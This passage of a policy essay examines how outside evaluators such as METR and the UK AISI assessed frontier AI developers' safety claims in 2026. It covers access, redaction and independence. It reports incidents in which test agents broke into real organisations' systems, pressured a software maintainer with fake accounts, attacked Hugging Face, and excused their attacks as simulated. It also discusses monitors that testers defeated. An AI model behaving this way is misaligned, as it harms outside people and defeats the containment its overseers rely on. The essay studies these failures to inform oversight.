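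Giving an agency that much discretion makes political misuse easier. An official who can hold back a product worth billions can ask for favours unrelated to safety, and a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to agree quietly. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would make this harder, but officials would still have to use judgement. Lifland considers contested decisions unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but still supports the power to block releases over trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

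David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase usually means that an industry has taken control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic drafted its own test for when the government could block a model, and mandatory testing costs a rich company proportionally less than a new competitor. A revenue threshold like California's would ease the burden on new competitors, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

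Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. Amodei asks for a power that the government could use against Anthropic's own models, including ones still in training, and wants the company to remain liable in court. Keeping the current arrangement would not free the government from company influence either, because officials and developers settle the terms in private under the unpublished framework.

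Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei's motives as much as Sacks does but reaches the opposite conclusion. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. On that view, a company's proposal for a government veto may be self-serving and still worth adopting, as long as Congress writes the criterion.

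## What outside evaluators could conclude by late 2026

Some outside evaluators already publish opinions on developers' safety claims without a legal role. METR, the research organisation that introduced safety frameworks, published the most detailed ones of 2026. In October it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the argument weak.

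### METR's review of the August risk report

The argument takes up a long section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section works like a safety case, with eight main claims, each resting on its own evidence. Four of them do much of the work:

- The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
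- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely.
- If a model is misaligned in ways Anthropic already knows about, or only in some circumstances, safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes are likely to prevent a catastrophe.
- If a model has hidden misalignment everywhere, the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one.

The last claim is modest, so the case depends heavily on the first two. Anthropic also said it could be wrong if its models had stronger covert capabilities than it believed, if abilities changed suddenly as it trained larger models, or if the models recognised tests more often than it thought.

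Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". They lacked the access to staff and systems that METR later gained.

METR's best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk.

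The reason for a low estimate affects how long it will last. Take an invented model with a 10% chance of having harmful aims. If it has them, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is able to carry out a catastrophe, and that monitoring would miss half of such attempts. The risk is then

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

Its successor is more capable and has a 1 in 10 chance of being able to carry out a catastrophe. With the same training and monitoring, the risk rises to 1 in 200. To bring it back to 1 in 20,000, monitoring could miss only one attempt in 200 instead of one in two. A developer that relied on limited capability for the first model would need far better safeguards for the second, and METR's agreement about the first would not be evidence that the developer had them.

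METR published its review on 20 October, about three months after the date the review described. By then it had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as well. If evaluators can no longer establish what a model can't do, they lose METR's main reason for calling the risk low.

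The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing what a monitor missed could help a person or a model get past it. But even if every sentence in the public report was true, a careful reader would have trusted the monitoring too much.

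Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or vetoed it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they clarified some wording and improved part of their method after the company's feedback, but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting outside reviewers call its central argument inadequate, although the public would probably never have heard about a veto.

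Anthropic has responded more broadly by letting evaluators see more. It announced deeper access for METR five days before the review came out. More access would help with the weak evidence on monitoring, but it would not provide the missing methods for ruling out misalignment, because Anthropic's own staff don't have them either.

An earlier review followed a similar pattern. Anthropic had argued in a February report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating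 it.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields. Anthropic planned to revise its public report after the review. An outsider can therefore improve a company's argument and supply evidence the company lacked, at least about what a model can do.

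Neither review set a threshold for acceptable risk, and the field has no agreed number for "low" risk. METR checked Anthropic's estimate of the risk but did not decide how much risk the company may impose.

### Access, redaction and the right to publish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) describes a pilot that ran in February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public information it could disclose.

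The arrangement that began in October is more ambitious. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic compared the team to examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the evaluators may publish their conclusions and that the company has no veto.

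Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and not depend on it financially. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, which fits poorly with the spirit of that rule. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked.

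In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, the nonprofit laboratory that studied how models adapt to their users; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

| Arrangement | What evaluators see | What the company can hold back | Who controls publication |
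|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and private information | Any non-public information it does not approve for release | METR, after the companies' approval of disclosures |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anything | Anthropic, which could veto |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Specific sensitive information | METR |
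| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Confidential information | The assessors, though OpenAI can request a delay |

The scope matters most when evaluators find something unexpected. A METR employee with broad access to Anthropic can trace a suspicious finding into another team's systems, but an assessor at OpenAI may have to ask for a wider scope. A delay could also matter if it moved a critical finding from the week before a launch to the week after.

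Under the announced terms, no evaluator can stop a release or a training run. Evaluators' only sanction is to publish their findings, which can have some legal force. If a developer declared a risk low and METR published evidence that it was high, California's attorney general would have a good starting point for a claim that the company had made a misleading statement under SB 53.

### A verdict with most of the evidence removed

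In November METR published a much deeper assessment of Anthropic, for which it saw a private version of the Risk Report and a great deal of other internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

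Protecting research secrets is a better reason for redaction than avoiding embarrassment, because spreading those secrets could itself increase the danger. But a company would also want to keep them for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't separate the two motives. Krywko had anticipated this problem in a September article on AI auditors. Amodei had promised not to redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

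METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which in this case is a lot. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant.

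On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Greater access had allowed an outsider to challenge the company on a question that previously only its staff could judge with much confidence.

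In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra considered it premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute and the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra argued that outsiders would do more good by producing new evidence, as scientists do.

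Published evidence would let rival companies copy what works, let scientists with no stake in AI join the debate, and let the public judge the evaluators. If an evaluator reports only that the risk is low, the public can't tell whether it was rigorous or just friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make full openness impossible, and says that METR did not share all its methods in the Hugging Face case either. But a report from which the company has removed most of the best evidence falls well short of full openness.

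### How independent are the evaluators?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic could take back whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges suggests that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to financial auditors.

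Working inside the company could bring evaluators even closer to it. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk there and go to Friday staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

METR's reviews are some evidence against the strongest version of this charge. An organisation that wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have pointed out that the company had miscounted a survey answer, or called its main safety report far from adequate. METR is also well funded for its size, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But its reviews in May, October and November all accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion. That may well have been right each time, but with so much evidence withheld, outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

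Gyges has a stronger case about authority, as Karpf did in objecting to the comparison with bank supervisors. Anthropic's agreement with METR is voluntary, so the company could end it if it disliked a report.

Greater access also increases the risk of theft, because every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

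### What the incidents of 2026 revealed about earlier assurances

Incidents that became public that summer provided a rough check on what companies and evaluators had said earlier. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

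Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these only in August, while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the set contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

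In February, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy in March. METR had doubts about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, but neither organisation knew about the fourth case, in which a version of the model had already entered a stranger's computer system. An evaluator who reads everything a company has written can still miss what the company hasn't noticed. Still, METR contributed to the discovery, because preparing records for an outsider led Anthropic to look in a place it had overlooked.

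Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. Amodei has since agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment.

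In another case, the evaluator was a government body, Britain's AISI. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a hacking test. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In 10 of 122 runs, across several models, an agent had acted against real people and organisations without permission.

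Claude Mythos 5 accounted for most of these. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of the model's 43. If the two organisations counted the same way, that leaves one in the other 79 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

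The model had often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the scenario to test that excuse. They found that the model gave invalid justifications for its belief, and that it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

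That advice would change how a developer reads its own results, because developers can conveniently discount a failure by saying of the model that "it thought it was a simulation". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic still disagree about how much of the improvement in newer Claude models is explained by better training.

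OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month. By then, OpenAI had been inviting independent evaluations before its launches since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they covered autonomy, deception and hacking. METR published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an Apollo assessment of the model for deception, scheming and sabotage, dated 9 July.

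Those evaluations covered GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to sell. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an unreleased model inside OpenAI's testing environment, so even a perfect evaluation of GPT-5.6 would not have covered the containment that failed. METR had warned about this gap in a January 2025 post, which argued that models can be dangerous before their public release. It published an investigation of the attack in August, and its president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate in September. OpenAI later admitted to California that it had lost control of agents far more often than it had disclosed, which suggests that outsiders had been relying on an incomplete record.

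In each of these incidents, containment, monitoring or both failed, and both are part of the case for calling catastrophic risk low. The incidents don't disprove that claim, since none came close to a catastrophe. They are also poor evidence about the filters on products, because the models were running without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Two of the three testing environments belonged to outside evaluators, who also need good safeguards. METR's initial scan of its tests found no sign that its agents had hacked anyone.

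### What government institutes have published

Most of the findings AISI published in 2026, including automated jailbreaks and monitors that look better in tests than they are, reveal weaknesses in safeguards or in safeguard tests. After its own incident, AISI strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring, and it now says a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

AISI can tell a developer that it broke a filter and how long that took, but it has no power to order a repair.

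Governments that have such power have published less. American officials have not explained why they let Claude Fable 5 back on the market in July, and the European Commission had not announced any model evaluation by early December.

### What outsiders can judge now

Evaluators are most convincing when they find a fault. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research did the same with OpenAI's monitoring in October, with a similar result. Neither company has said how many such vulnerabilities it would tolerate.

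Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Nobody yet knows how often METR and another group would agree if they examined the same company with the same access.

The confidence ratings below are rough judgements based on the attempts described so far, and they assume that evaluators have the best access any developer now offers.

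| What an outsider might judge | Confidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a promised filter was running on all traffic | High | Staff to trace every route to the model |
| Whether a misuse filter or a monitor has serious weaknesses | High if testers find one, much lower if they find none | Staff and time |
| Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | Moderate, and falling | Methods, as abilities become harder to measure |
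| How much risk of misuse remains | Low | Methods for estimating attackers' numbers and persistence |
| Whether a capable model would behave well outside tests | Very low | Methods |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | No basis for an outside verdict | The missing criterion |

Nearly all outside evaluators still lack access, and this is their main obstacle. For the six METR employees at Anthropic, access is now a smaller problem than the lack of reliable methods. The last row would stay the same even if they could read every file in the company.
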